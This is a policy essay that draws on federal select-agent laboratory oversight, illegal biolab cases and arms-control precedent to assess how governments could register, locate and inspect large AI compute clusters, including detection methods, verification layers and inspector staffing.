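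People keep quiet about undeclared material mainly because reporting it can get them punished, and a better form won't change that. Holding a select agent without registration can bring civil or criminal penalties, so a scientist who reports an old vial also admits a violation, and could avoid trouble by destroying it instead. Owners of undeclared AI chips would face the same choice. A new register could reduce the problem by letting owners correct their entries without penalty for the first year or so.

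### Reedley and Las Vegas

People who run a secret laboratory won't report it, and officials found two recent American examples largely by luck. In December 2022, code enforcement officer Jesalyn Harper noticed a garden hose sticking out of a warehouse in Reedley, a small California town. The hose violated the building code, so she went in. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Select Committee In-Depth Video Outlining Investigation into Biolab in Reedley California* (2023), she found laboratory equipment, dangerous chemicals, and freezers and other containers holding thousands of vials, some labelled in a code that no one deciphered.

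*Two Illegal Biolabs Reveal Gaps in U.S. Biosecurity* (Howell, 2026) reports that CDC identified at least 20 infectious agents there, including HIV, tuberculosis and the deadliest form of malaria. None of those three is a select agent, so the laboratory didn't need FSAP's permission to hold them. Most other American biosafety policies apply only to federally funded research, and this was a private business that also packaged counterfeit medical tests.

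One freezer was labelled "Ebola", which is a select agent. Han reported in the South China Morning Post that CDC, citing protocol, did not test unlabelled samples. The House committee complained that without tests it could not fully assess the danger. A CDC spokesperson told Newsweek that the agency had no authority to investigate the building or seize samples on its own. If so, the law had a gap in CDC's powers as well as in its list. An authority that searches for undeclared sites needs the power to enter and test on reasonable suspicion, and so would a regulator of AI clusters.

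Police arrested the laboratory's owner, Zhu Jia Bei, in October 2023. More than two years later, in early 2026, officials found a suspected second laboratory in a house he owned in Las Vegas, after several visitors reported becoming "deathly ill". Howell writes that Zhu was apparently able to keep it running from custody. But the FBI said that many of the materials had degraded in poor storage, which is also consistent with the site having been abandoned. The decay made the agents hard to identify, so it is unclear whether keeping them in the house broke FSAP's rules.

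Howell treats the case mainly as a threat from China, but accepts that Zhu may just be an opportunistic criminal. Zhu's suppliers matter more for the design of a register. He and his associates bought pathogens from accredited American companies, because the United States does little to monitor who buys organisms that are not on the list. Equipment is also easy to get. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) found that federal agencies sold export-controlled surplus laboratory equipment to apparent resellers from 2022 through 2025.

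Nobody knows how many other laboratories like these exist. GAO told Congress in 2007 that no federal agency even knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had, because none was responsible for counting them. The FSAP register doesn't give the total because it leaves out laboratories that hold only unlisted organisms. According to Howell, about a quarter of American pathogen research takes place in the private sector.

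Members of Congress responded to Reedley with two bills. The Preventing Illegal Laboratories and Protecting Public Health Act would require regular evaluations of high-containment laboratories and create a federal team to deal with suspicious ones. The STOP Health Threats Act would give local officials the tools and training to recognise an illegal laboratory. The second bill is closer to what worked in Reedley, where a hose in a warehouse wall led to the laboratory's discovery. Evaluations of known high-containment laboratories would not have found it.

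### From a satellite image to a number of chips

A large AI cluster is much easier to find, because it needs a great deal of power and must get rid of the heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that analysts with no official powers look for three features that together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, a row of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

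The search usually starts with a news story or a company announcement. After the New York Times reported Amazon data centres in Mississippi, the analysts scanned images of Madison County for newly cleared land and recognised buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Sometimes, like Harper, they are lucky, as when they were looking for part of a Meta data centre and found Amazon and Microsoft sites in the same business park.

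The next step is to estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat, so the cooling capacity has to be about equal to the computing load. Epoch AI used the specifications of hundreds of cooling products to build a model that estimates a unit's capacity from its type, floor area, and the number and size of its fans. An image of a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, shows seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model estimates their capacity at 210.5 MW, almost exactly the figure calculated from the water flow in a permit document.

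Suppose that a site with this much cooling held only H100s. Cooling also removes heat from lights and power supplies, so assume that its capacity is 10 per cent more than the computing equipment draws. For companies such as Google, Epoch AI takes the whole site's peak power to be 1.2 times that of the computing equipment. With the 1.4 kW per H100 used earlier, the sum is:

210 MW ÷ 1.1 ≈ 191 MW for the computing equipment

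191 MW × 1.2 ≈ 229 MW for the whole site

229 MW ÷ 1.4 kW per chip ≈ 164,000 H100s

About 80 per cent of Epoch AI's power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In this example, that gives a range of 117,000 to 229,000 chips, all above the 100,000 that would have met the cluster threshold in President Biden's executive order. But with an estimate of 100,000 chips, the true number could be between 71,000 and 140,000. An authority can therefore use images to choose which sites to visit, but not to determine whether a site near the threshold is over it.

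The type of chip adds more uncertainty. If no document names it, the analysts infer it from what the owner was buying about three months before the site opened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that computing per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year, so an error of one year in the chip's age could matter more than the error in the power estimate. Misidentifying the cooling equipment is worse. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, they got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

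Epoch AI reduces these errors by comparing sources. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, it had six estimates of each building's power, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

The sites Epoch AI has found hold a little under half of the world's AI computing capacity, though in November 2026 the plausible range was 30 to 78 per cent. Most of the owners were not trying to hide these sites. Several had published their plans, and Elon Musk had posted about his on social media. A government could also use utility records and better satellites, but an owner who wanted secrecy would leave fewer clues.

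### Permits, purchases and people

A cluster leaves traces on paper as well as on the ground.

| Trace | Who could supply it | How an owner could obscure it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat from the building | Operators of satellites and drones with thermal cameras | Move into a building that already gives off heat |
| Electricity demand | Power companies | Generate power on site or take over a factory's supply |
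| Building and air-quality permits | Local governments | Convert an existing building |
| Orders for chips, cooling and transformers | Manufacturers and distributors | Buy through shell companies |
| Imports | Customs agencies | Mislabel goods or route them through another country |
| Loans, insurance and large payments | Banks and insurers | Pay from a secret state budget |
| Knowledge of what the site does | Builders, technicians and researchers | Employ few people and threaten those who talk |

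Air-quality permits are especially useful in the United States, because data centres normally need one for their diesel generators. The permit gives the number of generators and the capacity of each, and the total is often roughly the site's peak power. A company serving customers would have to keep its machines on during a power failure, but a secret training site could do without generators. Its operator would lose some time and restart the run from the last saved point.

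Spending is harder to disguise. Epoch AI puts the typical cost of a data centre at $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, including the chips. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs 140 MW, so it would cost about $4.2 billion. A private company could hardly spend that much without banks, suppliers and auditors noticing, though a government with a large military budget might.

Insiders can explain things that images don't show. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes and interviews as likely to be effective, because staff can describe what a company is developing as well as where its chips are. How well this works depends on the risks staff face if they talk. An American engineer might lose their job, while an engineer on a secret state project could go to prison. Foreign intelligence agencies might have to intercept messages or recruit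 a source to learn about such a project.

### Small sites and shared buildings

Epoch AI warns that it could miss many data centres below 100 MW, which together might hold significant computing power. On the assumptions used earlier, a 100 MW site has about 71,000 H100s and can finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 54 days. So a good public search could overlook a site capable of training a frontier model by the standards of 2023.

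Much smaller sites are even harder to find. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 MW, as much as roughly 5,500 American homes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with more than 10 MW, any of which would have enough power. A new 6 MW site would cost $180 million at Epoch AI's typical rate. It could finish a training run of 10^24 FLOP, MIRI's proposed limit, in about eight days.

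The best hiding place is probably an ordinary commercial data centre. More than 80 per cent of data centre power went to work other than AI in 2024, according to a Goldman Sachs estimate, so a data centre spotted by satellite is usually not an AI cluster. Some H100s are air-cooled, which makes them easier to place among other servers. Some buildings full of AI chips also look unremarkable from above. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects such designs to become less practical as chips draw more power in the same space.

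In a shared building, an undeclared cluster would be much easier to find from the landlord's records than from satellite images, because the landlord meters each tenant's electricity. The landlord would have reason to question a tenant who rents space for web hosting but draws several megawatts at a constant rate, day and night. Requiring landlords to report such tenants would extend the customer checks proposed for cloud companies to businesses that rent out only space and power.

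A state has more ways to hide a cluster than a tenant does. The US Navy has at least 100 reactors with electrical outputs from tens to the low hundreds of megawatts, so a country with a nuclear navy has experience generating that much power off the public grid. It could also put the cluster on a military base, where no building inspector would see the cooling hoses.

### One training run at many sites

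Hiding 100,000 chips in one building would be hard, but a developer could divide them among 20 buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers this case, with 5,000 H100s at each site. The usual way to train one model across several sites is to give each site a copy of the model and different training examples. The sites then exchange and average their corrections to the model, and continue from the same point.

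In ordinary training this exchange follows every step, and a slow connection makes that impractical. Take a model of 100 billion numbers at two bytes each, or 200 gigabytes. Sending a full set of corrections over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds, and receiving the average takes another 160. If a step of training takes 10 seconds, the chips would be idle 97 per cent of the time. But suppose that each site works alone for 500 steps before it exchanges anything:

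500 steps × 10 s = 5,000 s of work

320 s ÷ (5,000 s + 320 s) ≈ 6 per cent of the time idle

Working alone also makes the sites' copies of the model drift apart, so the averaged model may learn less from the same amount of computing. This loss tends to grow with the number of sites. A developer can reduce it by having the sites exchange corrections more often, but they then spend more time idle.

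Developers have shown that both approaches work, though not yet together at the scale that matters here. Google trained its largest first-generation Gemini model across several data centres, exchanging data between them at every step. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites public estimates that the run used 12 to 19 groups of 4,096 chips, or roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips in total. But Google's own very fast network connected those sites, and a secret project would have to build or rent a similar one.

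In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, over ordinary internet connections, using up to 14 servers at a time across three continents. It reported that the machines spent 83 to 96 per cent of their time computing. The run took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, so a run of 10^26 would be more than 1,600 times as large. INTELLECT-1 is good evidence that a slow network is not a fundamental barrier to training across distant sites, but much weaker evidence that training would work across 20 sites with 5,000 chips each.

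Even a heavy penalty in time and money might not deter a government. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a hypothetical 30 per cent penalty as well within a state's means. A run of 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 H100s would then take 50 days instead of 39 and cost about $240 million instead of $185 million. With a 100 per cent penalty, the run would still take only 11 weeks.

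Splitting the run does create more places where something can go wrong. Each site needs power, staff and a landlord or builder. If each had a 5 per cent chance of discovery, independently of the others, the chance that an authority would find at least one of the 20 would be:

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 per cent

Finding one undeclared site could lead inspectors to the others through shared suppliers or network connections. But a government that can hide one site on a military base can probably hide several, so the chances of finding each site are not independent.

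Spreading a cluster across more buildings also doesn't reduce the number of chips the developer needs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends watching data centre construction but relying more on tracking chips from the factory. This seems right for a secret state project. For domestic regulation, where most companies obey the law and employees can speak to officials, searching for large sites may be enough.

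### Laboratories are easier to hide, for now

Zhu's second laboratory fitted into a house. A small laboratory needs little electricity, one person can run it, and bacteria can grow from a single vial, so the owner needn't keep buying them. From above, it would look like the buildings around it. A cluster of 100,000 H100s, by contrast, costs billions of dollars, needs a substation, and depends on chips that only a few companies can make.

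That difference will shrink if training becomes more efficient. If the computing needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, a run that needs 100,000 H100s today would need only 5,000 about three years from now to finish in the same number of days. The site to look for would then draw 6 MW instead of 140 MW.

Accidents can also expose a secret laboratory. The Las Vegas house came to light because visitors fell ill, but a cluster would not infect its visitors. Clusters also have to be found sooner. Officials who find a secret laboratory after several years can still remove what is in the freezers, whereas 5,000 H100s can finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in 77 days. Satellites can pick up the cleared ground and first roofs of a new site months before the chips arrive, which is the best time to intervene, but they would not see these signs if the cluster were in a converted warehouse.

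## What inspectors check in a laboratory and could check in a data centre

The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) inspects laboratories for registration and renewal, and also makes spot checks. It may also send inspectors after a release or a worker's exposure, or when a laboratory has left a serious fault uncorrected. In 2024, FSAP reported 196 inspections. CDC did 119 alone, APHIS did 24 alone, and the two did 53 together. With 230 registered entities, that averages about one inspection per entity every 14 months.

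### How an FSAP inspection works

One or two inspectors can inspect a simple laboratory in a day, while a large one can take ten people a couple of weeks, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017). Inspectors work through the checklists described earlier, comparing vials with the inventory and reading training records.

Inspectors can enter any registered laboratory without warning. In February 2017, the programme decided to make all its routine visits between renewals unannounced. A study by Bjork and Sosin of about 2,250 violations, cited by Anderson-Samways and Acharya, found that unannounced inspections uncovered more high-risk violations than scheduled ones. Two of the former inspectors Anderson-Samways and Acharya interviewed said that laboratories expecting a visit could clean up and even fudge data.

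After the visit, inspectors compare what they saw with the regulations and grade each departure as low, moderate or serious. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* explains that some findings can stop a laboratory's work immediately. The laboratory receives a written report and often has to correct the problems inspectors found. A laboratory with serious or repeated violations may go onto a corrective action plan, and the government can fine it up to $500,000 per violation.

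The Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final reports in 2025, 88 per cent of them within its target of 30 business days. The government shutdown that autumn caused all but one of the 20 late reports, according to the Federal Select Agent Program (2026). In 2016, CDC sent 27 per cent of its reports late, and one took 224 business days. Slow reports matter because a laboratory may keep making a mistake until inspectors report it. In 2025, the program also sent two urgent notices, called immediate action observations, about violations that could not wait for the full report.

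### Two anthrax accidents

In 2014, staff at CDC laboratories may have been exposed to live anthrax bacteria that colleagues thought they had killed. CDC then stopped shipping high-hazard biological materials while it reviewed its procedures, as Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says* reported that July.

In May 2015, the Defense Department discovered that its laboratory at Dugway, Utah, had mistakenly sent live anthrax bacteria to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years, though nobody fell ill.

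Scientists often kill a pathogen, or "inactivate" it, so that others can study it without high containment. Dead anthrax looks the same as live anthrax, so counting tubes and reading labels won't reveal a mistake. Someone has to test whether the bacteria still grow. The Dugway laboratory tested its material but ignored results showing that the treatment had not worked well enough. In 2015, the health department recommended considering independent tests of select agent material.

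FSAP's inspectors did not check whether methods like these worked, because the programme considers that the laboratory's job. Some experts GAO consulted thought this gap may have contributed to the accidents of 2014 and 2015. New regulations in January 2017 required laboratories to validate their inactivation methods. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) could not establish how many incidents of failed inactivation occurred from 2003 through 2015.

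GAO's experts also complained that inspectors spent too long counting vials. A thief could take a little material from a vial and grow more elsewhere without changing the count. Some laboratories said inspectors carefully checked that a "Rob" in one record was the "Robert" in another. APHIS officials acknowledged that it is much easier to confirm that a door has a lock than to confirm that the people behind it are working safely.

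Laboratories sent FSAP 273 reports of releases in 2024, and none of the releases led to illness, death or spread. This is reassuring about accidents that staff notice, but less so about mistakes that look like normal work. Dugway's shipments, for example, continued for 12 years before anyone recognised the problem.

### Inspecting the government's own laboratories

CDC and APHIS both own laboratories that FSAP inspects. In 2012, they agreed that APHIS would lead inspections of CDC's laboratories, and in March 2015 they agreed that CDC would lead inspections of the agriculture department's laboratories. But APHIS led at least three inspections of those laboratories later that year, including one of an APHIS laboratory. Its officials told GAO that they had overlooked the new agreement.

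Penalties were uneven too. Only one of the ten registrations that FSAP suspended or revoked from 2003 through 2016 belonged to a federal laboratory, and no federal laboratory had received a fine. The health department's inspector general reasoned that fining one would bring the government no money overall and would work less well than a corrective action plan. That may be true, but it also means that the threat of a fine applies mainly to non-federal laboratories.

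Anderson-Samways and Acharya add that the Army's own inspectors usually inspect Defense Department laboratories. If they were responsible for inspecting Dugway, the 12 years of live shipments were partly a failure of the military to inspect itself.

GAO now lists all 11 of its 2017 recommendations as implemented. CDC and APHIS lead the inspections of each other's laboratories and check this arrangement before each visit. An outside review in March 2019 made eight more recommendations on independence, and FSAP had acted on several by September 2020. FSAP also started scheduling inspections by risk, using scores for a laboratory's size, its agents and its past violations.

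These changes reduce the conflict of interest, but the inspectors still work for agencies that own laboratories. Great Britain avoids this by using a separate health and safety agency. An AI inspectorate would need similar separation. RAND's example puts it inside the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business. Some of the clusters the inspectorate would inspect might also belong to the government.

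### A data-centre inspection, from easy to hard

The checks in the table apply to a hypothetical site that declares 100,000 H100s, in 12,500 servers of eight chips each, and that an authority has the legal right to enter. The easiest check comes first.

| Check | What it can prove | Access needed | Does it exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building against declared design | The site's maximum power and cooling, and whether it has undeclared halls | Entry and engineering drawings | Yes |
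| Chip count | The declared chips are there | Server halls and serial numbers | Yes |
| Seals and cameras | Nobody moved or opened a server unnoticed | Permission to leave equipment on site | Ordinary ones do; tamper-proof server enclosures need development |
| Network layout | Which chips can work together on one job | Cable plans, switch settings and network traffic | Inspection of cables, yes; trusted traffic monitors, no |
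| Power records | When the chips were busy, and roughly how busy | Meters near the chips | Ordinary meters do; tamper-detecting ones need development |
| Job logs | What the operator recorded about each job | Operator's and customers' records | Yes, but an operator can falsify them |
| Re-running samples | A declared job produced the declared result | Weights, data, code and a trusted computer | Research methods only |

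An engineer can check a data centre building much as they would a laboratory, by comparing the transformers, cooling units and server halls with the drawings. But a laboratory's ventilation is a safety measure because it keeps organisms inside, whereas a data centre's cooling mostly shows how many chips the building could support.

The count takes longer but requires no new technology. If scanning a server takes two minutes, 12,500 servers take about 417 hours, or roughly a week for ten inspectors. The total would be the physical count in the inventory balance. Inspectors with less time could scan a random sample instead.

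A count is only valid for the day of the visit, so inspectors could put seals on the servers and leave cameras running between visits. But staff would have to break seals to make repairs. If one in a hundred of a site's 12,500 servers needs opening each month, they would break 125 seals a month for innocent reasons. Inspectors could review the video of some repairs and compare the parts removed with the inventory, but they would also have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the cameras.

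### Finding out what the chips computed

A laboratory's hazard leaves physical evidence. An inspector can examine the doors and filters around a freezer of plague bacteria, and a laboratory test can identify the bacteria. An inspector walking through a data centre cannot see whether a training run is permitted or forbidden, just as no one could tell by looking at Dugway's tubes whether the anthrax in them was alive.

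Surprise visits are less useful in a data centre than in a laboratory. An operator can stop a job while inspectors are still at the gate, and a job may have finished long before they arrive. FSAP's visits are 14 months apart on average. In that time, a 100,000-chip site could complete ten training runs of 10^26 FLOP, at 39 days each. Inspectors would therefore need records that are made between visits and that the operator cannot alter.

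**Network layout** narrows down what the chips could have done together. In the earlier example of a model with 100 billion numbers, each copy of the model has to send 200 gigabytes of corrections after every 10-second step:

200 gigabytes × 8 ÷ 10 s = 160 gigabits per second

Inspectors who found only 10-gigabit links between two groups of servers could rule out ordinary training across them. But if the groups exchanged corrections only every 500 steps, average traffic would fall to about 0.3 gigabits per second, which those links could easily carry. A slow network is therefore weaker evidence against training methods designed for slow networks than against ordinary training.

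Power records show activity over time. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes meters that could report a chip's energy use remotely and detect tampering, along with monitors that record how much data chips exchange. Long periods of heavy computing with regular, heavy data traffic between chips would suggest a training run. But the readings would not show what the chips were computing, so inspectors could not use them to distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one of the same size.

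Inspectors could also miss jobs small enough to fall within their margin of error. If they could estimate the site's total work only to within 5 per cent, an operator could divert 5,000 of the 100,000 chips unnoticed. Those chips could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about eight days.

Inspectors could learn more about the purpose of the work from **job logs**. Data centres already record which customer used which chips and when, to assign jobs and send bills. Inspectors could use these logs for the compute accounting described earlier and check them against the power readings. However, an operator and a developer who collude can produce matching logs that describe a forbidden run as a permitted one that uses the same power.

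**Re-running samples** is the closest equivalent to testing a tube of anthrax. During training, developers regularly save copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, so that they can restart after a failure. An inspector could choose a checkpoint at random, load it onto a trusted computer, repeat the next stretch of training with the declared data and code, and compare the result with the developer's next checkpoint. The two should be very close, though not always identical, because rounding can differ when chips add numbers in a different order.

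Suppose that a developer divides a run of 10^26 FLOP into 1,000 stretches and lies about 100 of them. If the inspector re-runs 30 stretches chosen at random, the chance of including at least one false stretch is:

1 − (900/1,000 × 899/999 × … × 871/971) ≈ 96 per cent

This check uses 3 per cent of the original computing, or 3 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take about 23 days on 5,000 H100s. If the developer lied about only 10 stretches, the check would have a 26 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would require re-running about 260 stretches, more than a quarter of the whole run. Ten stretches amount to 10^24 FLOP, so a developer could hide a violation of MIRI's limit by lying about a small part of the run.

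Re-running a declared job doesn't reveal an undeclared one on other chips, so the authority would still have to use the meters and logs to account for the rest of the site's computing. Developers might also design data or code to pass the partial re-run while concealing the job's real purpose, and researchers don't yet have reliable tests for that.

### Six layers of verification

Because each method has gaps, researchers propose combining them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND and four colleagues, sets out six ways to check rules on large-scale AI computing. It draws on a literature review and 18 expert interviews, and it is a working paper that had not yet gone through formal peer review. The six approaches, which the paper calls layers, are:

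| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip runs only approved system software and keeps signed records of its work | A supplier or skilled attacker could compromise it; older chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Devices copy the data passing between chips and compare it with declared jobs | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
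| Sensors outside the chip | Meters estimate total computing, while trusted chips re-run samples | Technical problems remain, and the sensors are imprecise |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Loyal accomplices may stay silent |
| Staff interviews | Inspectors look for contradictions between accounts | People can lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Others may be unable to check the evidence |

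FSAP already relies on interviews, and governments could start interviewing data-centre staff and protecting whistleblowers fairly quickly. The three technical layers would depend less on people telling the truth, but Baker and colleagues expect skilled evaders to get around them until the hardware and methods improve greatly.

A complete layer would have to show that the declared work happened, that it followed the rules, that declared sites did no other large-scale work, and that no large clusters were hidden. A developer who wants to cheat will exploit whichever of these checks is weakest. If inspectors would catch 95 per cent of false declarations but only 20 per cent of undeclared jobs, the developer will run an undeclared job and face a 20 per cent chance of discovery. Raising the first figure to 99 per cent would not change that risk.

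The layers are meant to back each other up. If three independent layers each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation, together they would have an 87.5 per cent chance. But independence is hard to achieve, because a corrupt site manager could interfere with both the network taps and the power meters, and might also choose which staff the inspectors met.

### A jointly trusted data centre

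*Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues led from the University of Oxford, says that compliance with rules on what data centres compute cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. The report makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that developers will learn to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency and that algorithms will improve quickly.

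In one proposed scheme, data centres would install hardware built only for verification, which could collect evidence where the work took place. The parties would also create a shared data centre, whose equipment they had all checked. It could examine that evidence and run tests on confidential material without revealing it. If a domestic regulator used the scheme, the parties would be the government and the developer.

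Experts disagree widely about whether hardware like this is realistic. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars, including production at scale, to impossibility. These estimates are for checks between states, which must withstand a hostile government's skills and budget. A domestic authority has an easier task because it can enter without an invitation, question employees and punish false statements. It could therefore start with less reliable equipment, provided it treated an unusual reading as a reason to investigate and not as proof of guilt.

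### Protecting trade secrets

A laboratory inspector may learn confidential information, and FSAP keeps laboratories' locations and agents secret from the public. The risk of a leak is greater in AI because inspectors would need the weights, data and code from a declared training run to check it fully. An official who copied those files could give a competitor a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

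One answer is to load the files onto a secure machine that lets very little information out. The 200-gigabyte model in the earlier example contains 1.6 trillion bits. A test that reports only "pass" or "fail" releases one bit. Even 1,000 such tests would reveal far too little to reconstruct the weights, though a badly designed test could still expose a particular secret.

Confidential computing, which some cloud providers use to prevent themselves from seeing customers' data, could help with this. The developer supplies an encrypted model, the authority supplies encrypted tests, and both review the program that will run the tests on the model. The chip then runs that program and signs the result. Neither side has to see the other's files, so the developer can't train its model to pass those specific tests.

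The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, has piloted confidential safety tests with the AI developer Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on privacy technology. The pilot shows that a developer and a government can use the method when both cooperate. Baker and colleagues think attackers could probably break current versions, so the pilot is weaker evidence that the method would stop a determined cheat or spy.

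A simpler arrangement might be enough at first. The authority could keep a small group of sealed, offline servers at the developer's site and use them to re-run samples. The files would stay in the building, and inspectors would take away only a signed result. Developers would still have to trust that nobody had installed a hidden transmitter, and the authority would have to trust that nobody had altered the servers between visits. Both sides could examine the equipment before sealing it.

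Verification equipment that monitors every job could also reveal a company's research plans or a customer's private data to whoever controls it. Limiting the equipment to very large sites and agreed tests would reduce that risk, and would be far less intrusive than checking every university server. It would also fit a register meant for frontier clusters.

### Finding enough inspectors

In August 2017, CDC had 51 inspector positions, seven of them vacant, and APHIS had 11. Together they were responsible for 276 registered laboratories, or between four and five per position.

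A register of very large clusters might need a similar number of people. Suppose that it had 100 sites and that each needed ten inspectors for two weeks a year, as the largest laboratories do. That comes to 2,000 inspector-weeks. CDC limits its inspectors' travel to 40 per cent of their time, which leaves about 18 weeks a year on the road:

2,000 ÷ 18 ≈ 110 inspectors

A government could easily afford an agency of that size. If the threshold fell far enough to include 500 sites, the authority would need about 550 inspectors to keep the same schedule, and it would probably have to rely more on remote monitoring.

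Anderson-Samways and Acharya expect AI experts to be harder to hire as inspectors than life scientists. They consider FSAP's in-house staff mostly adequate, since most laboratory representatives told GAO that the inspectors had appropriate expertise, and the great majority of inspectors had advanced degrees, often doctorates in microbiology or veterinary medicine. They suggest that the government may attract life scientists more easily because it runs important institutions in their field and the difference in pay is probably smaller.

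Even FSAP has had trouble keeping its inspectors' skills up to date. A 2015 internal CDC review noted complaints that inspectors varied in skill and approach. Some presented their own idea of good practice as a legal requirement. APHIS had so few specialists that it asked a security expert to inspect ventilation systems, which prevent pathogens from escaping. One former inspector told Anderson-Samways and Acharya that some recruits came straight from university and received five days of training. By September 2020, FSAP had created a 12-course programme for new inspectors and six courses for experienced ones, according to GAO.

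Five days would be far too little for someone expected to spot a disguised training run, but much of a data-centre inspection doesn't need an AI researcher. Electrical engineers can check the building and meters, auditors can count chips and compare records, and network engineers can examine the cables. A smaller team of machine-learning specialists could design the re-run tests and investigate results that don't match.

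The specialists would need time to keep learning. FSAP inspectors told GAO that heavy travel and competition for training funds kept them from attending conferences. The problem would be worse in AI, where an inspector who had not followed new methods of training models for two years might not recognise what a developer was doing. The authority could take advice from outside experts, as Britain's laboratory regulator does, and reserve for its own staff the power to enter sites, order corrections and stop work. It would have to keep those advisers off cases involving their employers, which may be difficult when so many leading experts work for the companies under inspection.

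## Inspection between states

A national authority can register the clusters on its own territory, but the companies that use them may be in other countries. For example, some Malaysian data centres rent restricted chips to Chinese customers. Scher and colleagues, who wrote MIRI's draft treaty, describe a company in one country that hires an employee in a second to operate chips in a third. All three governments could keep accurate registers without any of them seeing the whole project.

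Model weights are even easier to move across borders, since anyone with access can send the file abroad in minutes. The copy is then outside the jurisdiction of the authority that licensed the training run.

Strict rules in one country could also lead developers to build elsewhere. President Trump said in November 2026 that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). That would keep more American clusters where an American register could cover them, but it would not affect foreign ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped advancing AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped and nobody else did, the next developer might take a couple of years to catch up. These are rough estimates, and a register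 would slow developers much less than a halt would.

Governments may also want to hide their own clusters. A rival state has little reason to trust such a government's inspectorate to report them, so it will want to send its own inspectors or rely on neutral ones.

### A ban on biological weapons without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectorate. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto an investigation. Russia made such a complaint in 2022, accusing the United States of military biological work in Ukraine, but only Russia and China voted for an investigation.

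The Soviet Union helped negotiate the convention and then secretly ran the largest known biological weapons programme. After Russia admitted this in 1992, the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to visit one another's biological sites. Teams visited several, including sites owned by the American drug company Pfizer, but the arrangement collapsed within a few years and never opened Russia's military laboratories.

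From 1995 to 2001, the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have added verification. States would have declared certain facilities, including biodefence sites and some high-containment laboratories. A new international organisation would have visited randomly selected declared facilities and investigated suspected violations.

The Bush administration rejected the draft in July 2001. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a visit to a declared site proves little about what happens there at other times. It also thought that inspectors might learn American biodefence secrets and drug companies' commercial secrets. Other governments also disagreed about the text, especially about export controls. The negotiators needed consensus, so the American decision ended the talks.

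The protocol's supporters thought even imperfect visits would make cheating harder and riskier. Their argument is stronger for AI clusters than for laboratories, because inspectors can count chips, and a large cluster is hard to move or clean up before a visit. The American objections still apply to checking what the chips compute, because that can expose a developer's most valuable secrets.

Smallpox is an exception to the lack of international inspection. Teams from the World Health Organization (WHO) normally visit the two authorised repositories every two years to check safety and security, and a WHO committee reviews the research. The arrangement is manageable because there are only two sites and both governments have agreed to it. But the teams don't search for undeclared virus, and they didn't find the forgotten vials in Maryland.

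Elsewhere, each country supervises its own laboratories, and the guidance varies widely. In its 2026 comparison, GAO identified ten key components of American biosafety and biosecurity practice and looked for them in the guidance of ten other G20 members. Nine of the ten had documents comparable to at least one component. Australia, Canada and China had language comparable to most of the extra American precautions for high-risk agents such as Ebola virus. GAO did not assess how well each country enforces its guidance.

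China's place on that list suggests that rivals can adopt similar safety rules without a treaty. Similar rules for clusters would make it easier for one country to accept another's inspection reports, but the country accepting them would still have to trust the inspectors.

### Who inspects under arms control treaties

Rival states have more experience inspecting each other in arms control. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, in Russia, for thirteen years. They watched every truck that left to confirm that none carried a banned missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

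*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, was published in June 2026 by the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. It analyses inspection in past treaties using the centre's database of 99 ways of verifying compliance, drawn from 33 treaties dated 1959 to 2015. It sorts inspectors into three kinds: those the parties send to each other, those who work for a body the treaty creates, and those borrowed from an existing organisation.

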